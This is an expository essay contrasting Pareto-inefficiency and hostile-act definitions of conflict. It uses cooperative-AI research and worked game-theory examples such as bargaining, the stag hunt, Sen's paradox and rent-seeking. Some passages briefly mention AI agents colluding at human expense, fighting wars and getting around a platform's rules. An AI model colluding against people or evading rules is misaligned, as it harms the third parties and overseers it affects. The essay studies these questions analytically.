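# When Pareto inefficiency and hostile acts disagree about what counts as conflict

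## Two definitions of conflict and the four possible verdicts

In ordinary speech, a conflict is a fight or something close to one, such as a war, a lawsuit or a feud between neighbours. Some researchers who use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, define conflict by the outcome of an interaction rather than by what the parties did. They call an interaction a conflict when its outcome could have been better for everyone involved. These researchers include several who study how artificial intelligence (AI) agents deal with one another.

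Pareto inefficiency and hostile acts usually occur together. Wars and lawsuits cost a great deal, and both sides could usually have reached the same settlement without paying for the fight. But value can also be wasted when nobody has attacked anybody, and an attacker can sometimes take what he wants without wasting anything. Such cases count as conflict under one definition but not the other, so what a rule against conflict forbids an AI agent to do depends on which definition whoever wrote it had in mind.

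### Efficiency and the frontier

Economists take their exact definition of "better for everyone" from Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, explains it with two farmers, Anil and Bala, who each choose between a mild method of pest control and a harsh pesticide. If both choose the mild method, each gets a payoff of 3 (a number that stands for how much a person values an outcome). If both spray the pesticide, each gets 2. If only one sprays, the sprayer gets 4 and the other gets 1.

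One outcome Pareto-dominates another when at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Mild control by both dominates spraying by both, since each farmer prefers 3 to 2. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no available outcome dominates it. Of the four outcomes, only spraying by both is inefficient. The other three form the Pareto frontier, which is the set of efficient outcomes.

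Efficiency in this sense is a weak standard. An efficient outcome need not improve on an inefficient one. The outcome in which Anil gets 4 and Bala gets 1 is efficient because any change would leave Anil worse off, but it does not dominate the inefficient outcome in which both get 2, since Bala prefers 2 to 1. In a starker example from CORE Econ, a distribution of food that leaves some people starving is efficient as long as somebody enjoys, even a little, all the food that the starving do not get.

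Whether an interaction can go wrong in this way depends on how far the parties' interests clash. In a constant-sum interaction, such as chess, the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so one side's gain is the other's loss and every outcome is efficient. In a game of common interest, the players want the same thing. Mixed-motive interactions fall between these two, with interests that partly agree and partly clash, as the farmers' do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on how AI systems can cooperate, points out that games of pure opposition make up only a small part of a standard catalogue of games.

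### The inefficiency definition

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a technical report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the outcome of a mixed-motive interaction a "conflict" whenever it is off the Pareto frontier. Their definition covers war and litigation, but also fishermen emptying a shared lake and governments undercutting one another's regulations until all of them have worse laws than they wanted. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that other writers often use the word more narrowly. They chose the broader definition to distinguish conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal.

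Their own examples do not always fit the wording. They list coercion and extortion as conflict, but if the victim gives in at once, nothing may be wasted, and the outcome can then be Pareto efficient.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) use the word more carefully in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence of posts about possible wars between artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with abilities about as broad as a human's). The second post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, defines "costly conflict" as an outcome to which all the agents involved prefer some other outcome. It also keeps the ordinary notion of conflict, which includes conflict that is not costly in this sense. An agent that acts from pure spite, or would rather punish its opponent forever than accept a settlement it dislikes, may leave no outcome that both sides prefer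 to the fight. Hammond and colleagues define conflict itself as an outcome that all sides would prefer to avoid in favor of another, so on their wording a spiteful attack of that kind is not conflict.

Clifton and colleagues call the reliance on inefficiency "arguably a limitation" in their first footnote. It does not single out especially bad conflicts or distinguish a catastrophe from a case where agents gave up some value but avoided catastrophe, as they might by following a cautious procedure for bargaining across different standards of fairness. A failed trade and a war that killed millions are both inefficient, and the definition does not measure how inefficient each one is.

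There is also a small formal difference between the two statements. Hammond and colleagues use the standard frontier, so they require only that some agent could have done better and none worse. Clifton and colleagues require that every agent prefer the alternative. Game Theory 101's online lecture *Pareto Efficiency* gives an example in which one outcome pays the two players 12 and 2, and the other pays them 9 and 2. The first outcome dominates the second on the standard definition, although the second player is indifferent. If those are the only two outcomes and the players end up at 9 and 2, the result counts as conflict for Hammond and colleagues but not for Clifton and colleagues. This difference disappears if the players can make small payments to each other, since the player who gains 3 can give the other a small part of it and both will then prefer the change.

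Pareto efficiency is a thin standard, but people who disagree about fairness can still agree on it. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on how learning agents might come to cooperate, equates a failure to cooperate with a Pareto-inefficient outcome and proposes efficiency as a goal for such agents. He argues that stronger goals are problematic because one side may consider a division fair while the other considers it exploitation, even when both can see all the payoffs. Efficiency requires only that the two sides not miss an easy gain for both. Because it is neutral about fairness, it cannot be used to tell which side robbed the other.

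### The hostile-act definition

Under the hostile-act definition, an interaction is a conflict if a party commits a hostile act, whatever the outcome. A narrow version of the definition treats force, threats of force, seizure, sabotage and fraud as hostile when the other party has not consented. A broad version includes any act meant to leave another party worse off. Suppose a man who dislikes his neighbour tries to spoil the sale of the neighbour's pump by truthfully telling the only buyer where to find a cheaper one. His act is hostile under the broad version but not the narrow one, because he used neither force nor fraud.

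The narrow version has a precedent in political philosophy, the non-aggression principle, which forbids forcible interference with another's person or property except in response to such interference. Ayn Rand and Murray Rothbard gave it influential forms in the twentieth century. Most of its adherents also count a threat of force as aggression. They commonly regard theft as an indirect form of force and fraud as an indirect form of theft, and they hold that consent can make permissible what would otherwise be aggression. The principle is what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a side constraint. It forbids an act outright, whatever its results, so someone who accepts it may not commit a small aggression even to prevent a larger one.

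The principle's main difficulty is that it does not settle who owned what. This remains a problem when the principle is used as a test for conflict, because taking a thing is seizure only if it belonged to somebody else. If A stole a pump from B last year, B commits no theft by carrying it home tonight. The inefficiency definition requires only the payoffs, not a theory of ownership. But payoffs are often hard to know, whereas a witness can usually recognise evidence of a hostile act, such as a broken lock.

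Economists who study war and litigation use a definition of conflict that also starts with what the parties do. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict as interaction in which parties choose costly inputs that are "adversarially combined against one another". For example, each side hires soldiers or lawyers to counteract the other side's. This definition is wider than the narrow list because it includes hiring a lawyer, which is neither force nor fraud. It is also narrower in one respect, because the inputs must be costly, and a thief who walks through an open gate while the owner sleeps spends almost nothing. Requiring costly inputs makes it likely that whatever counts as conflict under this definition is also wasteful.

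Both definitions differ from a conflict of interest, which CORE Econ says exists whenever one party can gain more only if another does less well. Nearly every honest bargain involves opposed interests of this kind. Two friends who find a $100 note, for example, have a conflict of interest about how to split it. They are in conflict under the inefficiency definition only if they leave the note on the ground or tear it up in the struggle, and under the hostile-act definition only if one of them snatches it or cheats.

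Recent writing on AI agents blurs the line between having conflicting incentives and acting on them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a legal paper, says that conflict among humans "arises whenever individual incentives diverge from the collective good". Hammond and colleagues say nearly the same but write "can arise", which is a large difference because temptation is common and people often resist it or find a way around it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) uses "conflict-of-interest" both for agents whose goals clash over scarce goods such as appointment slots and for agents that try to get around a platform's rules. The clash over slots is a conflict of interest in the textbook sense, but getting around the rules is an action, which may or may not be hostile.

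### One pump, four verdicts

A owns a pump that is worth 40 to A and 100 to B, who has land to water and plenty of cash. Nobody else is affected, and money can change hands freely. A sale at any price between 40 and 100 would leave both better off. Below, each person's payoff is the pump's value to them if they hold it, plus any money they receive and minus any money they pay.

| What happens | A ends with | B ends with | Total | Off the frontier? | Narrow hostile act? |
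|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B buys the pump for 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 | No | No |
| No sale; A keeps the pump | 40 | 0 | 40 | Yes | No |
| B seizes the pump at no cost | 0 | 100 | 100 | No | Yes |
| B seizes the pump and wrecks it | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The sale at 70 is not a conflict under either definition. A would have preferred 80 and B would have preferred 60, but that is only a conflict of interest.

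Now suppose that each misjudges what the pump is worth to the other. A believes it is worth 150 to B and will not sell for less than 120. B believes A has hardly any use for it and will not pay more than 35. Both hold out until the growing season is over. Nobody has lied, threatened or taken anything, but 60 has been lost, because a sale at 70 would have left each of them 30 better off. This is a conflict on the inefficiency definition but not on the hostile-act definition.

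If B steals the pump, with no loss to anyone but A, the verdicts are reversed. The pump is now with the person who values it most, the total is 100, and no alternative helps A without hurting B, because returning the pump or paying A for it would leave B with less. A has lost 40, but efficiency compares an outcome with the available alternatives, not with what people had before. This result depends on B valuing the pump more than A does. If it were worth only 20 to B, B could sell it back to A for 30 and both would gain, so the theft alone would be inefficient, but theft followed by ransom would be efficient.

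The table leaves out A's anger, the lock A will now buy and the nights other owners will spend on guard. If it included these losses, most real thefts would be Pareto inefficient, so we can expect the two definitions to agree often. They are still not the same, because the objection to theft does not depend on these losses.

Economists teach the hostile but efficient case to beginners. In CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game*, a landowner, Bruno, forces a woman, Angela, to work by threatening her with physical harm. She works eight hours a day and produces 46 bushels of grain. Bruno keeps 31 and leaves her 15, just enough that she would gain nothing by disobeying. Giving Angela more grain would leave less for Bruno. If she got less, she would resist and he would get nothing. Changing her hours would reduce the most he could take. The allocation is therefore Pareto-efficient, though the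 textbook also calls it "very unfair".

CORE Econ then supposes that a law gives Angela a much better position. Under the new contract she works less, the harvest drops to 35 bushels, and she gets 23 of them while Bruno gets 12. This contract is off the frontier because both can gain by renegotiating it (they end with 32 bushels for her and 14 for him, and the harvest returns to 46). This is awkward for the inefficiency definition, which, taken literally, counts the lawful contract as a conflict but not the forced labour.

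The wrecked pump is a conflict under both definitions. B committed a hostile act, and both A and B would have been better off with a sale at 70. The lost sale also makes the wreck a costly conflict on the stricter test of Clifton and colleagues. Comparing the wreck only with A keeping the pump would miss this, because B gets 0 either way and so does not prefer that outcome.

Telling these four cases apart in tests of AI agents requires a measure of outcomes and a measure of conduct. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists one of each. The outcome measure is whether the agents reach Pareto-efficient compromises. The conduct measure is how often and in what manner they quarrel, as judged by a language model that reads their messages. The outcome measure alone would not flag the thief, and the conduct measure might not either if he sent no messages.

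### Three choices that can change an efficiency verdict

The verdicts in the table depend on assumptions about who counts, what options were available and when one judges the outcome. Changing any of these assumptions can move an outcome on or off the Pareto frontier, even though A's and B's actions stay the same.

Efficiency depends, first, on who counts as an affected party, meaning a person or agent whose gains and losses enter the sum. Suppose C lives next door to B, and B's pumping dries up C's well, costing C 80. The sale at 70 is still efficient if only A and B are counted, but not if C is counted too and can pay to stop it. If C gives A and B 35 each to call off the sale, A ends with 75 instead of 70, B ends with 35 instead of 30, and C loses 70 instead of 80.

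The literature on AI agents has the same problem on a larger scale. Hammond and colleagues use a separate category, collusion, for secretive cooperation at the expense of others, as when firms agree to keep prices high. The colluding firms may be on their own Pareto frontier while their customers pay more. Clifton and colleagues, in their introduction for the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguish conflict that is costly "by our lights" from conflict that is costly by the AGIs' own. Two AGIs might fight a war that neither regrets but that ruins everyone else, or they might cooperate well with each other at human expense.

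The verdict also depends on which outcomes count as available. The unsold pump counts as waste only because the sale counts as possible, though neither party could see that at the time. If the only possible bargains are those A and B would have accepted, given their beliefs, there is no waste and no conflict. Writers differ on which alternatives to allow. CORE Econ counts mild pest control by both farmers as an alternative, even though each, acting alone, does better by spraying. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026), which studies pairs of agents that must choose whether to explore, uses a stricter test for its strict dilemmas. It compares outcomes only with locally stable equilibria, meaning roughly that neither agent would gain by moving slightly away from them. Under that test, cases in which both agents could do better are rare, and most of the strict dilemmas are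 conflicts of interest. The same test would remove the farmers' problem from the list of conflicts, because mild control by both is not stable.

Whether a war is inefficient depends just as much on whether the alternatives include lotteries and payments. Clifton and colleagues discuss two countries that both want a holy site which they cannot divide. Suppose the site is worth 100 to each, each side loses 20 by fighting, and each has an even chance of winning, so that war is worth 30 to each on average. If no payment can make up for the loss of the site, the only peaceful outcomes are 100 for one side and nothing for the other. The side with nothing would rather fight, so no peaceful outcome is better than war for both, and the war is not inefficient. If the countries can also toss a coin for the site, the war is inefficient, because each side can expect 50 from the toss.

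The same example shows that whether a war is inefficient can depend on when one judges it. Ex ante, before the uncertainty is resolved, both countries prefer the coin toss to the war. Once the coin has landed, the loser must choose between nothing and a fight with an expected value of 30, so it has no reason to honour the result unless something binds it. If they do fight, one ends with 80 and the other with minus 20. Ex post, when the outcome is known, both would have done better if the eventual loser had handed over the site. So even if no coin toss were available, a war that was not inefficient ex ante would be inefficient ex post.

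An honest sale can also count as conflict under the Pareto definition if the outcome is judged in hindsight. Suppose the pump is worth 40 to A in any summer, but 200 to B in a dry summer and nothing in a wet one, and the two are equally likely. On the day of the sale, the pump is still worth 100 to B on average, so a price of 70 suits them both. If the summer turns out wet, the pump sits idle in B's shed when A could have used it, and the outcome is Pareto inefficient unless B sells it back.

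## Formal models of value lost without a hostile act

A and B left the pump unsold because each was wrong about what it was worth to the other. But a buyer and a seller can miss a sale that would have benefited them both even if they reason perfectly and know exactly how likely each possible value is.

### Why some worthwhile sales must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a seller who owns one indivisible object and a buyer who may want it. Each trader knows their own value for the object but only the odds of each value the other might have. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within some range. The ranges overlap, so neither trader can be sure in advance that a sale is worth making. Both traders care only about their average gain, and they measure the object's value and money in the same units.

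According to the theorem, no way of bargaining has all four properties of an ideal one: the object changes hands if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does; neither trader can gain by departing from the strategy expected of them; neither trader, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part; and no outsider has to put in money.

This covers haggling, sealed offers, arbitration and every other procedure, because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, a go-between could ask each trader in private for their true value, work out how rational players with those values would have played, and carry out the result. Nobody would gain by lying, since anyone who did would also have gained by playing the original game differently. It is therefore enough to show that no go-between who gets honest reports can meet the other three conditions.

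This is difficult because the go-between has to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose that each trader's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the go-between completes every sale in which the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. A seller with value v then sells with probability 1 − v. A seller whose value is slightly below v could pretend that it was v. She would sell just as often and for the same money as a seller with value v, but give up something worth a little less to her. To keep her honest, the go-between must let her expect a larger gain than the seller with value v, by at least the difference in their values times the chance of a sale. Adding up these small steps, starting from the seller with value 1, who must expect at least 0, gives the seller with value v an expected gain of at least (1 − v)²/2. This minimum averages 1/6 over all sellers.

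By the same argument, a buyer with value v must expect at least v²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two traders together therefore need 1/3. But the worthwhile sales create only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

The theorem does not apply if the pump is certainly worth less than 50 to A and more than 60 to B, because they can always trade at 55. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an exception in which the ranges overlap. The seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 leads to every worthwhile sale. This stops working if the values in between have even a small chance of occurring.

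Whether value must be lost also depends on people's attitudes to money. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that traders simply add the object's value to their money, and found that efficient trade is then sometimes possible. In a later version, they report that it is possible with realistic degrees of risk aversion, even when each side knows much that the other does not. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites a series of results in which the loss disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. So the loss is unavoidable for two traders of the kind in the model, but not in every sale.

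### How much the traders lose

Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a bargaining game in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The seller and the buyer each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

Suppose again that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each of them. Write s for the seller's value and b for the buyer's. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither gains by departing alone, they use these formulas:

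- asking price = (2/3)s + 1/4
- bid = (2/3)b + 1/12

To check the seller's formula, suppose the buyer uses his, so that his bids are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If the seller raises her asking price p slightly, she gains half the increase on every sale that still goes through, because the sale price is the midpoint of the bid and the asking price. But she loses the sales to buyers who bid just above p, each of which would have gained her p − s. These effects balance when (3/4 − p)/2 = p − s, which gives p = (2/3)s + 1/4. The buyer's formula follows in the same way from (q − 1/4)/2 = b − q, where q is his bid.

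A sale takes place when (2/3)b + 1/12 is at least (2/3)s + 1/4, which simplifies to b − s ≥ 1/4. The buyer must value the object at least 1/4 more than the seller does.

On a scale from 0 to 120, the pump sells only if B values it at least 30 more than A does. If it is worth 30 to A and 90 to B, A asks 50, B bids 70, and they trade at 60. If it is worth 60 to A and 84 to B, A asks 70 and B bids only 66, so the sale falls through and they lose the 24 in value it would have created.

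Each pair of values corresponds to a point in a square with sides of length 1. The buyer's value is higher in half of the square, so a sale would be worthwhile with probability 1/2. The buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 in a smaller triangle, which has two sides of length 3/4 and an area of 9/32, so a sale happens with probability 9/32. The difference is 7/32, so 7/16 of the worthwhile sales fail, or nearly 44%.

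The gains lost are smaller. A gap of size g has density 1 − g, so the expected gain from all worthwhile sales is the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1:

1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

For the sales that actually take place, the integral starts at 1/4 instead of 0:

(1/2 − 1/3) − (1/32 − 1/192) = 27/192 = 9/64

The traders lose 5/192 on average, which is 15.6% of the possible gain of 1/6. The share of gains lost is smaller than the share of sales lost because the sales that fail are those that would have produced the smallest gains.

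Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game gives these two traders a higher total gain on average. Many equilibria give less. For example, in the same sealed-offer game, it is an equilibrium for the seller always to ask 1 and the buyer always to bid 0, since neither can profit by changing only their own offer, and they never trade. A broker who controls the only channel of trade and wants the most profit will complete a sale only when the buyer values the good at least 1/2 more than the seller does. This eliminates half of the possible gains, although the broker has threatened nobody and told no lies.

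### Whether shading an offer is deception

A asked 70 for a pump that was worth 60 to her, and B bid 66 when it was worth 84 to him, so no sale took place. If shading offers in this way is a kind of fraud, such lost sales involve a hostile act and count as conflict under both definitions.

But A's sealed asking price of 70 is a sincere offer to sell at 70 or more, not a claim that the pump is worth 70 to her. B is not misled either, because in equilibrium he knows the formula she uses, so if he sees an asking price of 70 he can work out that her value is 60. If A instead told B falsely that she had turned down an offer of 80 from somebody else, she would be misstating a fact to change what he believes, which could count as fraud even under the narrow version of the hostile-act definition.

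On the broad version, the answer depends on what one compares B's position with. A's high price leaves B worse off than an honest price would, but no worse off than if she had never offered to sell, since he can refuse. A wants more money for herself, and B's loss is only a side effect. If every act with such a side effect were hostile, nearly every honest bargain would be a conflict.

Even if shading were deception, it would not explain the lost value, because exactly the same sales fail when both traders are honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe an equivalent procedure in which both traders report their true values to a go-between. The go-between completes the sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, at a price of (s + b + 1/2)/3.

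A fixed price does even worse in this example. Suppose a third person sets the price at 1/2 and each trader says yes or no, which gives neither a reason to lie. They trade only if the seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it. This happens a quarter of the time with an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8 and the traders lose 25% of the possible total. McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) showed that when the seller's median value is below the buyer's, the traders lose at most half of the gains because of private information.

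If A and B both obeyed a rule requiring honest offers in the sealed-offer game, every worthwhile sale would go through at the midpoint of their offers. But each would be tempted to cheat. On the scale from 0 to 120, an A who values the pump at 60 and knows that B bids honestly does best by asking 80. To catch her, an enforcer would have to know what the pump was worth to her, and the problem exists only because nobody else can know that.

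### Failure to coordinate

Players can also lose value without a hostile act when neither has private information. In a stag hunt, a game named after an example by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Either can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both. Both know all the payoffs, which are shown in the table with the first hunter's listed first.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
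|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunters expect each other to hunt stag, they do so and get 4 each, whereas if they expect each other to hunt hare, they hunt hare and get 3 each. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the first is better for everyone. Stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks the chance that the other will hunt stag is above 3/4. A hunter who puts that chance at 70% expects 2.8 from stag and 3 from hare, so he chooses hare, and if both hunters hold this belief, both hunt hare.

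Neither hunter has attacked or deceived the other, and neither would profit from doing so, but the outcome is Pareto inefficient. It counts as a conflict under the inefficiency definition even if only stable outcomes are allowed as alternatives, because hunting stag together is stable, unlike mild pest control by both farmers.

Clifton lists this case among the causes of costly conflict between rational agents, but thinks agents who can coordinate on an equilibrium are unlikely to settle on a bad one. Hammond and colleagues might call it miscoordination instead, because the two hunters have nearly the same goal. The hunters agree on which outcome is best and disagree only about who should go hungry if one hunts stag alone.

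### Sen's two readers

In the sealed-offer game and the stag hunt, a benevolent dictator who knew everything could prevent the loss without wronging anybody. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen found a case in which that is doubtful. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen asks whether a society can respect people's private choices and always avoid outcomes that everybody thinks are worse than another. His examples of private choices include the colour of a person's walls and whether to sleep on one's back or belly.

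His best-known illustration concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom he calls Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd reads it, or nobody does. They rank the possibilities as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to.

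If each man decides about his own reading, Prude leaves the book unread and Lewd reads it. Yet both men would rather that Prude had read it. The outcome is inefficient, so it is a conflict on the inefficiency definition, even though neither man did anything hostile.

Sen's theorem generalizes the point by showing that no rule for social choice can meet three demands at once: it must work for any preferences people might have, never choose an outcome when everyone prefers another, and give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. In the example, these demands produce a circular ranking. "Nobody reads" must rank above "Prude reads" because that choice is Prude's own business. "Lewd reads" must rank above "nobody reads" because that choice is Lewd's. "Prude reads" must rank above "Lewd reads" because both men prefer it.

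One solution is to disregard preferences about other people's private lives. If only each man's wishes about his own reading count, Prude wants to leave the book alone and Lewd wants to read it, so both get what they want and no value is lost. But someone then has to decide which preferences to exclude, and the inefficiency definition of conflict was meant to avoid such judgements by taking people's preferences as given.

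The case is also awkward because an all-knowing dictator could reach the efficient outcome by forcing Prude to read the book. Both men would be better off than when Lewd reads it, but forcing Prude is a hostile act even on the narrow version, unless he has agreed to it.

### Bargaining away a right

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen that people can waive their rights. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, sets out Gibbard's proposal formally. Roughly, a person's right to choose one outcome over another lapses if insisting on it would let others, by using their own rights or acting on a unanimous preference, bring about something he likes no better than the outcome he refused. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will use his own right to read it, which Prude likes less than reading it himself. So Prude waives his right and reads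 the book, which is the outcome both men prefer. In a passage reproduced in the Crooked Timber blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the two men agree that Prude alone will read it.

Making Prude and Lewd keep to the agreement is harder. Once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude would rather leave it shut, because his favourite outcome is that nobody reads it. He could turn the pages without taking them in, and no witness could tell. Somebody would also have to stop Lewd from reading the book later, perhaps by searching his house. If Prude changes his mind, the enforcer must either let him break the agreement or make him read a book he detests. The hostile-act definition permits force with consent, but it does not settle whether Prude's earlier consent still counts if he now refuses.

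Karni found that the proposal also rewards people for lying about what they want. In his example, taken from Gibbard, Edwin would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. If both are honest, Edwin keeps his right to stay single, and nobody marries. If Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin's right lapses, since insisting on it would lead to the outcome he likes least, and he marries her. Edwin can respond by pretending that he would prefer to see her marry the judge. Unless she then drops her pretence, she marries the judge, the outcome they both like least.

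Karni concludes that the result then depends on "threats, counter-threats, and cheating". A device meant to turn innocent waste into an efficient bargain can therefore introduce conduct that counts as conflict under the hostile-act definition. His example also shows that Edwin's freedom depends on which alternatives exist. If Angelina really would marry the judge, Edwin must give way, but if the judge leaves town, Edwin can stay single, even though nobody was going to marry the judge in either case.

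### Available to whom

One may object that much of this loss is not waste, because no procedure could have saved the 15.6%, given what each trader knew. It seems strange to say that two people are in conflict because they missed an outcome that only someone with both traders' private information could have arranged.

*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency. They differ in whether people's welfare is judged before anyone has private information, when each person knows only their own, or when everything is known. They also differ in whether they include incentive constraints, the limits that arise because people will not reveal information unless it is in their interest. A rule is incentive-efficient if no other rule that respects these limits would be better for everyone.

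If "available" means available to an all-knowing planner, every failure to complete a worthwhile sale is inefficient, because the planner knows that the pump is worth 60 to A and 84 to B and can order a sale at 72. Every outcome in which both hunters take hares or Lewd reads the book is also inefficient.

If "available" means available to the parties, the verdict depends on what prevented them from doing better.

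| What happens | Conflict if available to a planner counts | Conflict if only available to the parties counts |
|---|---|---|
| The best sealed-offer equilibrium misses a sale | Yes | No |
| The seller always asks 1, the buyer always bids 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Both hunters take hares | Yes | Yes |
| Lewd reads, and no contract could bind them | Yes | No |
| Lewd reads, though a binding contract was possible | Yes | Yes |

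The objection therefore applies to only some of the losses. Two traders who never trade could move to the better equilibrium without learning anything about each other's values. The hunters could reach theirs by agreeing to meet at the stag's usual path. In the sealed-offer game, the stricter standard applies to the rule the traders follow, not to a single missed sale.

Missed sales can become visible afterwards. When A and B open their offers and find 70 and 66, each can work out that the pump is worth 60 to one and 84 to the other, so they could both gain from a sale at 72. But if they had expected to reopen the bargaining, they would have made different offers. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers any later rounds too, so reopening cannot save every sale. Holmstrom and Myerson similarly found that everyone may vote to abandon an incentive-efficient rule once each person knows their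 own information. They call a rule durable if it can survive such a vote.

What people can achieve also depends on when they make their agreement. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found efficient procedures that need no outside money, but some people who already know their own values expect to lose by taking part. If A and B could bind themselves in spring, before either knew what the pump would be worth that summer, this drawback might not stop them, and they could get the full gain of 1/6. The same missed sale would then be a conflict if A and B could have signed such a contract, but not if they first met in July.

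If the inefficiency definition considers only alternatives the parties could have achieved, it may exclude some wars. Clifton gives private information as one of the main causes of war between rational actors. A country may attack because it thinks its opponent will probably give up quickly, and fight a long war if it is wrong. If no form of bargaining could have avoided that risk, the war is not inefficient by this standard, and neither is the failure to sell the pump. Clifton's own definition evaluates outcomes once everything is known, so it includes such wars but also the failed sale.

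The outcomes available to the parties also depend on what they can prove. The traders in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model can only make claims about their values. Clifton argues that an efficient equilibrium is always available to agents that can make binding commitments and can verifiably disclose private information on condition that the other side commits to a particular agreement. AI systems might do this by letting others inspect copies of them, though Clifton warns that such disclosure may be too difficult for very complex systems. On the parties' standard, two farmers who miss a sale because neither can prove what a pump is worth to them are not in conflict, but two AI agents are in conflict if they miss the sale because they didn't prove what they could have.

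## Formal models of hostile acts that waste nothing

A thief who takes something without breaking it has wronged its owner, but there may be no other outcome that both would have preferred. In simple models, seizure, threats, war and malice can all produce Pareto-efficient outcomes, though sometimes a very small loss is enough to make the outcome inefficient.

### Games in which nothing can be wasted

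Every outcome of a constant-sum interaction is Pareto efficient, whatever the parties do to each other. Their payoffs always add up to the same total, so one person can gain only if another loses.

Suppose two people find a $100 note, care only about money and value each dollar equally. They can split the note, or one can take it all at knifepoint without hurting the other. The payoffs add up to 100 either way. Payments and lotteries don't change the total, because a payment only moves money from one person to the other, and a lottery averages outcomes with the same total.

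Hammond and colleagues leave constant-sum settings out of their account of how agents fail to cooperate, because in such settings no agent can gain without a matching loss to another. This makes sense for their purpose, since the parties have no joint gain to miss. But it means that their definition of conflict excludes the robbery at knifepoint, both because the setting is not mixed-motive and because the outcome is Pareto efficient. The robbery is not collusion either, since the robber and his victim are not working together against a third person.

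Real robberies are seldom exactly constant-sum. Both people would rather avoid a stabbing and a murder trial, and this common interest makes the interaction mixed-motive. The bloodless robbery is still Pareto efficient, because an outcome in which somebody gets hurt has a total below 100 and so cannot dominate one with a total of 100.

### Theft, and the effort spent on it

In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) looks back on an argument he first published in 1967. At that time, economists measured the harm done by monopolies by counting the purchases that customers gave up because of high prices. They did not count the extra money that customers paid, since the monopolist gained what the customers lost. The resulting estimates were tiny, and two of them put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07% and 0.01% of national product.

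Tullock objected that a firm may have spent a great deal to get its monopoly. If a monopoly brings in $100 and a firm can drive out its rivals by investing $99, the firm will do so, using up nearly all of the $100. He included theft in the article because it works the same way: would-be thieves invest in taking things and would-be victims in keeping them. In a later article from 1971, quoted by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, he wrote that "the transfer itself may be costless" but that the prospect of it makes people spend resources on obtaining or resisting it.

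A small model gives an idea of how much they might spend. A thief and an owner both value a prize at 100. Each chooses how much effort to put in, and each one's chance of ending up with the prize equals their share of the combined effort. If the thief spends x and the owner spends y, the thief's expected payoff is

100x/(x + y) − x

The thief gains by spending slightly more until 100y/(x + y)² = 1. The owner's condition is the same with x and y swapped, so the two spend equal amounts, and 100/(4x) = 1 gives x = 25. Each then has an even chance of the prize and an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25. Together they spend 50, half the value of the prize, on ladders and locks.

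Both would do better if the owner paid the thief 30 to stay at home, which would leave them with 70 and 30. The contest is therefore a conflict under both definitions. The waste grows with the number of contestants. If ten people compete for the prize on the same terms, each spends 9, so together they use up 90 of the 100.

The waste in theft comes from the effort put into stealing and guarding, not from the taking itself. If a thief happens to pass an open gate that the owner has no means of guarding, he can steal without either of them wasting any effort. Two firms that lobby for the same import licence can waste just as much as a thief and an owner, without force or fraud. A referee for the *American Economic Review* advised Tullock to remove theft from his article before sending it elsewhere, but the journal that finally published it added "theft" to the title.

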